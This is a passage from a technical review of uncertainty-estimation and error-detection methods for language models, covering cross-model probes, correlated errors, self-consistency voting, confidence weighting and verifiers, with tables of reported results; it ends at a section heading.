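Tan and colleagues found that different models seldom repeat the same mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. This suggested a remedy, which they call a cross-model probe. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on its activations estimates whether the answer is wrong. The final score combines this estimate, s_V, with that of a probe on the first model, s_M:

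score = (1 − λ) s_M + λ s_V

They choose the weight λ that works best on a separate set of graded answers. The second model processes the answer only once, so this takes much less compute than drawing new samples from both models.

For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, adding the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. When the training questions came from TriviaQA instead, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83. Across all four models and both subjects, the average gain was about 0.06 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset and 0.08 when they came from different datasets.

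Part of the gain may come simply from using a better model. Tan and colleagues tried four different models as the second model on Qwen2.5-7B's answers, for which the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Second model | Best λ | Second model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

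With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight on the first model's activations was zero, so the larger model was acting only as a verifier. The two small models were slightly worse than the original probe on their own but still improved it, so they must have supplied information that the first model's probe lacked.

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) measure how similar a model's answers are to other models' answers, instead of to one another. Their method uses only the text of the answers and requires no graded examples. If two models each repeat a different wrong answer, comparing the models reveals the disagreement, even though each model's own answers are consistent. To keep compute equal, they compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

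Using several models improved the average AUROC on all ten tasks. The largest gain was 0.15, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Even among the 5% of answers where the original model varied least, other models disagreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Guessing would score 0.50, so the variation among Claude's own samples, which semantic entropy relies on, barely helped to identify its errors on these questions.

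The gains were smaller on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several valid answers, but models that learned the same misconception would also agree on the wrong answer. The method also works less well on summaries, since two models can write different good summaries of one document. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a related score that measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the first model's answer, so the second model doesn't need to write anything.

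### Errors that models share

Tan and colleagues' figure of 9.6% comes from one pair of models, the second five times the size of the first. It also counts only cases where the larger model gave the same wrong answer every time. Overlap was higher in other comparisons. In *HalluScore* (2026), GPT-5's errors often overlapped with another model's by less than 35%, but the overlap was 62% between Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet and 66% between two DeepSeek models. These figures count questions that both models got wrong, even if their answers differed.

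*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they often picked the same option, and that more accurate models did this more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, after accounting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If this trend continues, disagreement between models will reveal a smaller share of errors as people come to rely more on that disagreement.

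A common suggestion is to use models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using probes that judged whether fixed statements were true. If two probes accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false statements that both accept is

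p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two probes accepts 20% of false statements. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both probes accept 9.8% of false statements. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Replacing one probe with another that accepts only 10% of false statements, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.3%. In this example, using a more accurate second probe helps more than using one whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

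The correlations in the example are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found within and across model families for one type of probe. The benefit they measured was smaller than in the example: shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false statements. With another type of probe, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. On average, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. Agreement is more likely on true-or-false statements than on open questions because there is only one way to be wrong.

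Gorbett and colleagues can prove that two models share some errors without knowing the right answers. They give both models a pair of statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But the method misses a shared error when both models accept only the false statement, because neither model contradicts itself. On three of the datasets, contradictions revealed 5% to 39% of the errors that probes shared.

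### Errors that follow an earlier error

In a long answer, a model can also build on its own mistakes. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied answers in which one unsupported claim led to others. A Claude model with web search split each answer into claims and checked whether the evidence supported them. In Qwen3-8B answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, 50% of the claims that came right after an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those that came right after a supported claim.

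Chakrabarti compares the model with a stronger one, which he calls an oracle. For each possible next token x, the disagreement is the difference between the log probabilities that the two models assign:

δ(x) = ln p_M(x) − ln p_O(x)

Here M is the model and O the stronger model. The mean of δ, weighted by M's probabilities, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Chakrabarti calls this mean the bias and the variance of δ the risk. The average squared disagreement is then

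E[δ²] = bias² + risk

Suppose the weaker model gives G12C a probability of 0.95 and G12D 0.05, while the stronger model gives G12D only 0.0001. The entropy is low, at 0.20, and so is the bias, at 0.26. The risk is 1.86, because the weaker model picks G12D one time in 20 and gives it 500 times the probability that the stronger model does. If the stronger model had given the same probabilities as the weaker one, the risk would be zero and the entropy still 0.20, so the risk cannot be calculated from the weaker model's probabilities alone.

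Entropy, bias and risk all jumped at the first unsupported claim in answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The rise in entropy halved in less than one token, while the rise in bias took about three tokens to halve and the rise in risk, measured by its square root, took three to five. After choosing a false name or date, a model can continue fluently, so its next words are easy to predict even though they depend on an error.

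However, three to five tokens is only a few words. In Qwen3-8B, the square root of the risk later settled at 0.82, compared with 0.75 before the error, and entropy settled at 0.63, compared with 0.57. Both ended about 10% higher, which makes lingering risk a less convincing explanation for errors that come much later in the answer.

Chakrabarti then tested semantic entropy on unsupported claims. It was 28% to 34% lower on claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first unsupported claim in each answer. The sample had 10,900 of these later claims and 2,858 first ones. The ratio of later to first claims was lower in larger models, falling from about six to one in the smallest to just over two to one in the largest.

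Some of the drop may come from how he adapted semantic entropy to single claims. He sorted 25 other answers to the same prompt by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and used the entropy of these three groups as the score. If an answer describes the ceremony for an invented prize, the other 25 answers will probably not mention the ceremony. They then all fall in the "neither" group and the entropy is zero, although the model has not repeated the claim. Counting the answers that support the claim would flag it, and so might Farquhar and colleagues' method for paragraphs, which generates new questions about each claim.

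Chakrabarti also compared unsupported claims only with one another. If entropy was lower on later supported claims too, it could still be higher on the unsupported claims than on the supported ones, and semantic entropy would then rank them correctly. Chakrabarti does not claim to have measured how well semantic entropy detects errors among later claims.

In another experiment, the stronger model monitored the weaker one's output during generation and adjusted the weaker model's token probabilities to reduce the risk while keeping the bias the same. With the best settings for each model, this cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Chakrabarti describes this as an upper limit, since it requires running the stronger model alongside the weaker one.

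Measuring the risk also requires a stronger model. An overseer who has one could use it to check the answer or write a new one, and the most capable model has no stronger model to check it. A stronger model can also be wrong. If both models had learned that sotorasib targets G12D, they would agree on the wrong letter, and the measured bias and risk would both be close to zero.

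## Comparison with self-consistency voting

Developers sample a model repeatedly both to estimate its uncertainty and to improve its answers. In self-consistency, also called majority voting, a system samples several answers to a question and returns the most common one, even if it has fewer than half the votes. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed this for models that reason step by step before they answer.

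One example from Wang and colleagues is a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, where the problem is to find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B picked the most likely token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, but two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25. Wang and colleagues expected correct solutions to agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones, which can go wrong in different ways. With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

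"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" found that the vote was right more often when more samples agreed with it, and suggested using agreement to estimate uncertainty. Semantic entropy can be computed from the same samples to indicate how far to trust the answer chosen by voting. If most samples say that sotorasib targets G12D but several disagree, the vote returns the wrong mutation (the drug targets G12C), but the overseer can see from the entropy that the answer is uncertain. Neither method helps with an error that appears in every sample.

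### When more votes make an answer worse

Voting works if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. A vote over nine samples is then right 73% of the time. If the model picks the right one 40% of the time, the vote is right 27% of the time, and that figure falls towards zero as samples are added. With more than two possible answers, 40% can be enough to win, provided the wrong answers are spread out so that no single one is as common as the right answer.

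*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting hurts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question 64 times. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because the gains were rarer than the losses but larger. Voting can lower accuracy by at most five points on a question that a model gets right 5% of the time, but can raise it by almost 50 points on one that the model gets right half the time, if the wrong answers are scattered. Voting is therefore still the better choice for someone who wants as many right answers as possible.

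Agreement among samples was a poor predictor of whether the vote was correct. On the questions where the samples agreed most, Qwen's vote was right 52.5% of the time, while Llama's was right only 28.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Llama's vote was more accurate on the questions where its samples agreed least.

### Ding's audit of agreement

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined agreement on a larger scale, using 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Fifty-three people ran the models as an assignment in a graduate-level computer science course. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, with questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

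Ding compared the agreement rate on each question with whether the most common answer was right. The rank correlation was positive for all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. Because an answer is either right or wrong, even a perfect ranking would give at most about 0.87, so the upper end of this range is better than it looks. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and found AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85.

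The correlation was lowest for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, although this model agreed with itself most.

| Model on GPQA | Average agreement | Vote correct | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Vote wrong on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |

The first two rows cover the same questions. GPT-4.1's vote was wrong on 52% of all questions and on 48% of those with at least 80% agreement, so high agreement was almost useless for deciding whether to trust the vote. Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this.

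The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions or dates. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with known versions and a single prompt. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (89% against 82%), and both models were right 48% of the time. The new sample was too small to confirm that GPT-4.1's agreement also predicted correctness less well than mini's.

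Using many different prompts also has an advantage, because an error that recurs across them is unlikely to come from the wording of any one prompt. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who ran it. However, only two or three students on average ran each model on each question, and Ding warns that a few questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

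### Option order and other scores

On a multiple-choice test, samples can agree because the model favours a particular letter. To check this, Ding put the options of 48 GPQA questions in two new random orders and drew 50 samples for each. GPT-4.1 mini's vote chose the same answer, regardless of its letter, in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did so for 56%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whichever option was listed there, compared with the 25% expected if they chose each letter equally often.

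Accuracy also fell, from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. A bias against D cannot easily explain this, since correct answers were evenly split among the letters in the original order. The drop could be chance, since there were only 48 questions, or the models may have seen the questions in their original order during training. In either case, an overseer can shuffle the options before each sample, so that a preference for a letter produces disagreement among the samples.

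Ding also compared agreement with stated confidence and P(True) on 50 GPQA questions answered by GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). The intervals around these figures overlap almost completely, so the test does not show which is best. The program could extract a usable number for stated confidence on only 39 of the GPQA questions and 3 of 50 AIME questions.

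### Wrong answers that models share

If GPT-4.1's confident errors were specific to that model, a vote that included another company's model would often expose them. Ding tested this with three of Anthropic's Claude models, drawing ten samples for each question. The table covers the questions that both GPT-4.1 and the Claude model got wrong. The last column gives the share of answers expected to match, based on how often each model picks each letter.

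| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 46 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 of 46 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 of 46 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. All four models were wrong on six questions, but the answer key may be incorrect for some of them. That would make good models appear to share an error, so the true overlap could be smaller. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which the share of matching wrong answers was 60%.

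Opus 4.7 also resembled GPT-4.1 in giving more consistent answers than the smaller models in its family. On 88% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong on 36% of those questions, compared with 20% for Sonnet. Ding could not control the temperature for the Claude models or turn off their internal reasoning, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT-4.1.

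Zhang and colleagues asked how much of the agreement on wrong answers arises because the model tends to give a particular wrong answer to each question. They used some students' runs to estimate how often GPT-4.1 gives each answer to a question, simulated independent votes at those rates, and compared the result with another student's run in which the vote was wrong. The rates accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Differences in the rates between runs, perhaps due to different prompts, could explain the rest. Drawing more samples with the same prompt measures the tendency towards a wrong answer more precisely but does not remove it.

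### Switching reasoning on and off

Most leading models now reason at length before answering, and Ding did not study open models trained to do this. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is difficult because they usually differ in training as well. Althoubi, in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can turn reasoning on or off with the same weights. These two models and four other open models each answered 1,171 questions eight times in each mode they ran in, giving 74,944 samples.

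Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide. If a model gives n wrong answers to a question, and n_a of them are the particular answer a, the collision index is

C = Σₐ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

The index is the chance that two wrong answers, picked at random from the sample, are the same. Suppose three of eight answers are right and five are wrong. If the wrong answers split into groups of 2, 2 and 1, the index is (2 + 2 + 0)/20, or 0.2, and the right answer wins the vote with three. If they split into groups of 4 and 1, the index is 12/20, or 0.6, and a wrong answer wins with four, even though the share of right answers is the same.

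The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (maths) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (maths) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

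The index could be higher with reasoning on because reasoning models make fewer mistakes, and the questions they still get wrong may be the ones with a single tempting wrong answer. To check this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.12. The evidence is the consistent direction of these differences, since many are too uncertain to be convincing individually. Both models also come from one family.

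This should make voting less useful for reasoning models, but on MATH-500, going from one sample to a vote over eight removed about a quarter of the errors both for the four reasoning models and for the other four (counting each Qwen3 mode as a model). The reasoning models gained fewer points on average, 1.1 compared with 3.5, because they were already about 96% accurate and had less room to improve.

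Reasoning also reduced the number of questions on which the spread of wrong answers matters, so voting did not lose overall. If most samples are right, the vote is right however the wrong ones are distributed. In the Qwen3 models, the share of questions with fewer than half the samples right fell from 37% with reasoning off to 14% with it on. On questions where some but fewer than half of the samples were right, voting found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This difference fits the collision results but was not statistically significant.

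### Weighting votes by confidence

A natural improvement to self-consistency voting is to weight each sample by the model's confidence in its answer. The system adds up the confidence of all samples that give the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. If three samples give G12D with a confidence of 0.5 each and two give G12C with 0.8 each, the totals are 1.5 and 1.6, so the system returns G12C even though it has fewer votes.

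In 2022, Wang and colleagues weighted each solution's vote by its length-normalised probability. PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on grade-school maths problems with this method, compared with 74.4% for plain voting. The probabilities of its different solutions were so similar that the weights hardly mattered.

Althoubi tested 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight models and five question sets. Five combinations beat plain voting at the 5% significance level, but chance alone would be expected to produce about 14 such results. After correction for the number of tests, none was significant. Weighted and plain voting gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. With so few differences, the experiment could easily miss a small gain, though it makes a large one unlikely at eight samples per question.

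Part of the explanation is that a confidence score can be good at ranking questions but useless for ranking the answers to one question. Suppose a model is 90% confident in every answer to an easy question and 60% confident in every answer to a hard one. An overseer can use the score to choose which question to check, but weighting votes by confidence doesn't change the result because all the votes on each question have equal weight. Bahuguna found this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. The gap in log probability between the chosen letter and the next best was larger for right answers than for wrong ones across the whole test, but not among answers to the same question.

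Picking the single most confident answer can be less accurate than voting. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a model with 16 samples per trivia question was right 77.75% of the time when the most confident answer was picked, 78.59% with plain voting and 79.05% with weighted voting. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026), discussing a different score, offers two reasons why selecting the top-scoring response can do worse: it gives up the benefit of voting, in which scattered errors cancel out, and more samples give a bad response more chances to get an unusually high score.

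### Studies in which weighting helped

Two studies from 2026 found clearer gains. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, used the change in confidence during a solution. They measured the model's confidence in its next token over the first and last tenths of each solution. In solutions that reached the right answer, confidence tended to rise more. Their score for a solution is its average confidence plus a multiple, β, of this rise. An answer's total is then

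R(a) = √(number of solutions giving a) × (their average score)

The square root reduces the influence of the vote count, which would otherwise outweigh the confidence scores. With 512 samples per question on four maths competitions, four open models averaged 74.6% accuracy with this method and 69.2% with plain voting. In 32 cases only one method was right, and in 29 of those it was the new method.

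This conflicts with Althoubi's result less than it seems to. Weighting by average confidence alone, which is closer to what Althoubi tested, gave only 69.8%. With 5 to 15 samples, the new method's advantage over plain voting shrank to between 0.7 and 2.7 points in the two models tested. Wang, Liu and colleagues also left out Qwen3, the main model family in Althoubi's experiment, because its training controls entropy in a way that disrupts the pattern their method relies on. They needed some graded questions to choose β, and all their main tests were in mathematics. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that, with 128 samples, older methods of filtering by confidence mostly made little difference to the result of plain voting.

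In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) weighted votes by resampling instead of by the model's confidence. They cut each solution off after three quarters of its length and had the model write a new ending. In the simplest version, an answer that reappears gets a full vote. If the new ending leads to a different answer, the old and new answers get half a vote each.

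With two possible answers, solutions that change their answer add equally to both sides and cancel out. Let p be the chance that the first answer is right, and let r_C and r_W be the chances that right and wrong answers reappear. With enough samples, the right answer wins if

p × r_C > (1 − p) × r_W

On a set of olympiad-level science questions, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66% of its right answers but only 22% of its wrong ones. If those rates held for every question, the right answer would win whenever p, the chance that a sampled answer is right, was above about 25%, instead of the 50% that plain voting requires. But the model reproduced right answers less often on harder questions, so the rates do not hold for every question. The method also does not help against a wrong answer that reappears every time, because it does not penalize such an answer.

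Across five models and four benchmarks, this method typically reached 99% of the improvement available from plain voting, using a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to the same question ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 and was the highest of the methods compared in 15 of 20 cases. Stated confidence and P(True) often had AUROCs close to 0.5.

### Choosing answers, allocating samples and deciding what to review

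Plain voting is a sensible default for choosing an answer when answers are short enough to match. Weighting the votes is worth trying if it improves the particular model's results on graded questions. Semantic entropy cannot improve the choice, because it gives one number for the whole question. *VecCISC* (2026) describes a version of weighted voting in which a second "critic" model scores every solution. That may improve accuracy, but it adds considerable computation and makes the method more like verification than voting.

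Agreement is most dependable for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stops once the samples reach a consensus. It used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, and the vote was wrong just as often. Bahuguna tried a similar rule with the two small models, accepting the result if at least 75% of the first eight samples agreed and otherwise drawing 64. This used 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama, and changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. These rules work well even when agreement is a poor sign of correctness, because they only have to predict the result of the full vote, which may itself be wrong.

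Deciding what a person should review is harder, and the results depend heavily on the model. Suppose a person checks every GPQA question in Ding's data with less than 80% agreement. For GPT-4.1, they would review 23% of the questions and find about 29% of the wrong votes, little better than choosing questions at random. For mini with step-by-step reasoning, they would review 41% of the questions and find about 61% of the wrong votes.

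Althoubi's results are more encouraging about ranking. Agreement among eight samples had an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.90 for each model when all five question sets were combined, though the sets differ greatly in difficulty, which makes ranking easier. A trained combination of agreement and five other signals did no better than agreement alone on the four sets it had not been trained on. The reasoning mode left fewer errors for a person to find but made agreement somewhat worse at identifying them. On those four sets, agreement's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.89 to 0.83 for Qwen3-32B.

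The review also has to be more accurate than the vote. Ding simulated a system that sent questions with low agreement from cheaper models to more expensive ones, ending with GPT-4.1. Its best accuracy was 36%, compared with 40% for using mini on every question. GPT-4.1 was the most expensive and most consistent of the three models, but it was less accurate than mini on these questions.

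## Comparison with verifiers

Flagging an uncertain answer helps only if a person or system can then settle it. GPT-4.1 often failed to do so in Ding's chain of models. Samples from the model that wrote the answer cannot settle it when the model repeats an error. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, calls self-consistency a weak verifier built from the model's own distribution.

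Stronger verifiers use evidence from outside the model's output distribution. If a model names KRAS G12D as sotorasib's target in every sample, a program that looks up the drug label can still find the mistake.

### Kinds of verifier

Reward models learn from graded solutions. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to score whole solutions to maths problems, and in 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues trained one to score individual steps. Multiplying the step scores gives a score for the whole solution. If ten steps each have a 0.98 chance of being right and one has a 0.20 chance, the solution scores 0.16, and a person can use the low step score to find the step to check. Grading steps takes more work than grading final answers, because someone has to judge every line.

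A general-purpose model can act as a judge without special training. It reads the question and a proposed answer, writes a critique and gives a verdict. Like the second model in a cross-model probe, it can catch errors that the author model repeats, but it may share that model's misconceptions. A judge with a search tool can also consult documents, as Chakrabarti's claim checker did. Search works well for questions about sotorasib, which has an official label, and less well for a popular myth that many web pages repeat.

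Formal proof checkers test whether a proof follows fixed rules, rather than estimating the probability that it is correct. In Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms by those rules.

Verifiers that give scores can also choose among several answers. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes two common methods. Best-of-N returns the answer with the highest score, while weighted self-consistency takes a vote in which each sample is weighted by the verifier's score instead of the model's confidence. Suppose the correct answer is G12C, and three samples answer G12D with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, while two answer G12C with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. Best-of-N returns G12D because of the one mistaken score of 0.9, but the weighted vote returns G12C, by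 1.5 to 1.3.

### Verifiers against majority votes

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for choosing among the same four answers to each question. Small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters wrote the answers. The questions came from grade-school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH-500) and an Indian engineering entrance exam (JEEBench). When the four answers disagreed, the verifier read one solution for each distinct answer, without knowing how many votes each had. The table shows the percentage of questions that each method got right.

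| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5 | 56.4 | 24.0 |
| Author model checks its own answers | 85.1 | 54.1 | 21.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b checks, using a fixed form | 93.5 | 62.3 | 27.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b judges freely | 94.1 | 66.0 | 36.7 |
| Perfect choice among the four | 94.5 | 68.8 | 41.8 |

The checker gpt-oss-120b is a larger open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. When it judged freely on MATH-500, it corrected 99 wrong majority answers and changed only five right ones to wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues designed the fixed form to improve the checking by requiring the model to quote the problem and check each condition a solution relied on, but the form made the checker too strict. It approved 87% of the right answers it examined on GSM8K, but only 25% on JEEBench.

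Half the questions were altered versions of the originals, and gpt-oss-120b had an advantage on these because its correct solutions had been used to help vet them. On the original questions alone, free judging still beat the vote by 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2 points.

The judge added 21% to 69% to the tokens used for the four samples. Agrawal and colleagues did not test whether using those tokens for more votes would have worked as well, but this seems unlikely because the fourth sample added only 0.6 to 1.4 points.

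They also did not ask gpt-oss-120b to answer the original questions by itself. If it could solve most of them, an overseer might as well use its answers instead of the small models'. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, recommends testing for this by giving the verifier the same question without the candidate answers. This matters because scalable oversight needs verifiers that can recognise right answers they could not have found.

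A verifier can be smaller than the author model if it has the right training. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a verifier with 8 billion parameters judged two answers at a time, and the system drew more only if the verifier rejected both. With answers from Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger than the verifier, the system reached 77% accuracy on the AIME 2025 maths competition and used 75% of the tokens that voting did. In tests with Qwen3-8B, the verifier beat voting when the system could draw only a few answers, but the two were about equal when it could draw many.

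How much a verifier helps also depends on the type of problem. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared a trained verifier with voting and with the answering model's own confidence, on questions that had produced both right and wrong samples. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the verifier chose a right answer 97% of the time, compared with 75% for voting and 76% for the model's confidence. On GSM8K, the verifier was right 77% of the time, voting 75% and confidence 63%. On the GSM8K questions where the majority was right, the verifier did worse than voting, choosing a right answer 93% of the time.

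### A comparison at equal cost

Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, compared a verifier with agreement among sampled solutions, using a similar number of output tokens for each. Their system rewrites an answer as a chain of steps, and language models judge whether each step has a valid justification. It certifies the answer if the chain passes and otherwise declines. On 100 science questions from GPQA, the system used about 45,000 output tokens per question, roughly the same as eight or nine ordinary solutions. The agreement method sampled eight solutions and accepted an answer only if all eight agreed.

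| Method | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step verifier | 35% | 87.6% |
| Eight samples, all in agreement | 35% | 82.9% |

The 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 points in favour of agreement to 19 points in favour of the verifier, so the experiment does not show which is better. Agreement improved with a larger budget. With 30 samples, those that gave a readable answer were unanimous on 41% of the questions, and the unanimous answers were right 92.7% of the time. This used about 1.6 times as many tokens as the verifier, counting both input and output.

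The judges in this system were copies of Qwen3-14B, the model that had written the answers. The system used a different model only to rewrite the answers as steps. The verifier therefore brought in little outside knowledge, which may be why it had no clear advantage, whereas gpt-oss-120b had a large advantage over small models.

This kind of verifier may decline an answer without having found anything wrong with it. In a diagnostic run with a weaker setup, Gupta and colleagues found that 52 of 88 completed problems ended before any judge had read a chain, because the system could not write a valid one. A person who received all the declined answers would spend much of their time on formatting failures.

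### Models that check their own answers

A model that judges its own answer re-examines it without any new knowledge. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested whether this check is worth the extra step. Five small models answered multiple-choice questions and then gave the probability that their answer was true, which is a simple form of P(True). Phalod compared this with the answer's length-normalised probability and its total probability, neither of which needs a second query. The table shows the AUROC for three of the models.

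| Model and questions | Length-normalised probability | Total probability | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

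On science questions, an overseer who tolerated a 10% error rate could have accepted 46% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers using self-verification, compared with 33% using total probability. On TruthfulQA, the same overseer could have accepted only 0.3% of answers using self-verification, compared with 12% using total probability. The comparison is not exact, because total probability sometimes selects a different answer from the one the model verified.

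Phalod suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning but miss a false statement that is fluently written. This fits the other evidence on misconceptions, though the two sets of questions differ in many ways. The prompt's wording also mattered. On TruthfulQA, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.62 when asked to audit the answer and 0.55 when asked whether the answer was correct.

In the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, self-checking made the results worse than plain voting. They explain this by comparing how often a checker approves right and wrong answers:

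Λ = P(approves | answer is right) / P(approves | answer is wrong)

This likelihood ratio is the factor by which an approval should raise the odds that an answer is right. On GSM8K, answers with three of the four votes were right 78% of the time, and those with one vote were right 10% of the time. An approval of the minority answer therefore justifies overturning a 3–1 vote only if its ratio is above about 32. The ratio was 1.6 for the author models' approvals and 47.5 for those of gpt-oss-120b using the fixed form.

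In one problem, a girl earned $4 for each time she mowed the lawn after the first four times. The author model quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that counted $4 for every mowing. In 83% of a small set of similar cases, the model discussed the relevant condition and still approved a solution that misused it.

These results are compatible with Phalod's success on science questions, because Phalod's scores had to rank different questions, whereas Agrawal and colleagues asked models to choose between answers to the same question. Confidence scores were often poor at choosing between answers in the voting experiments too.

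### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

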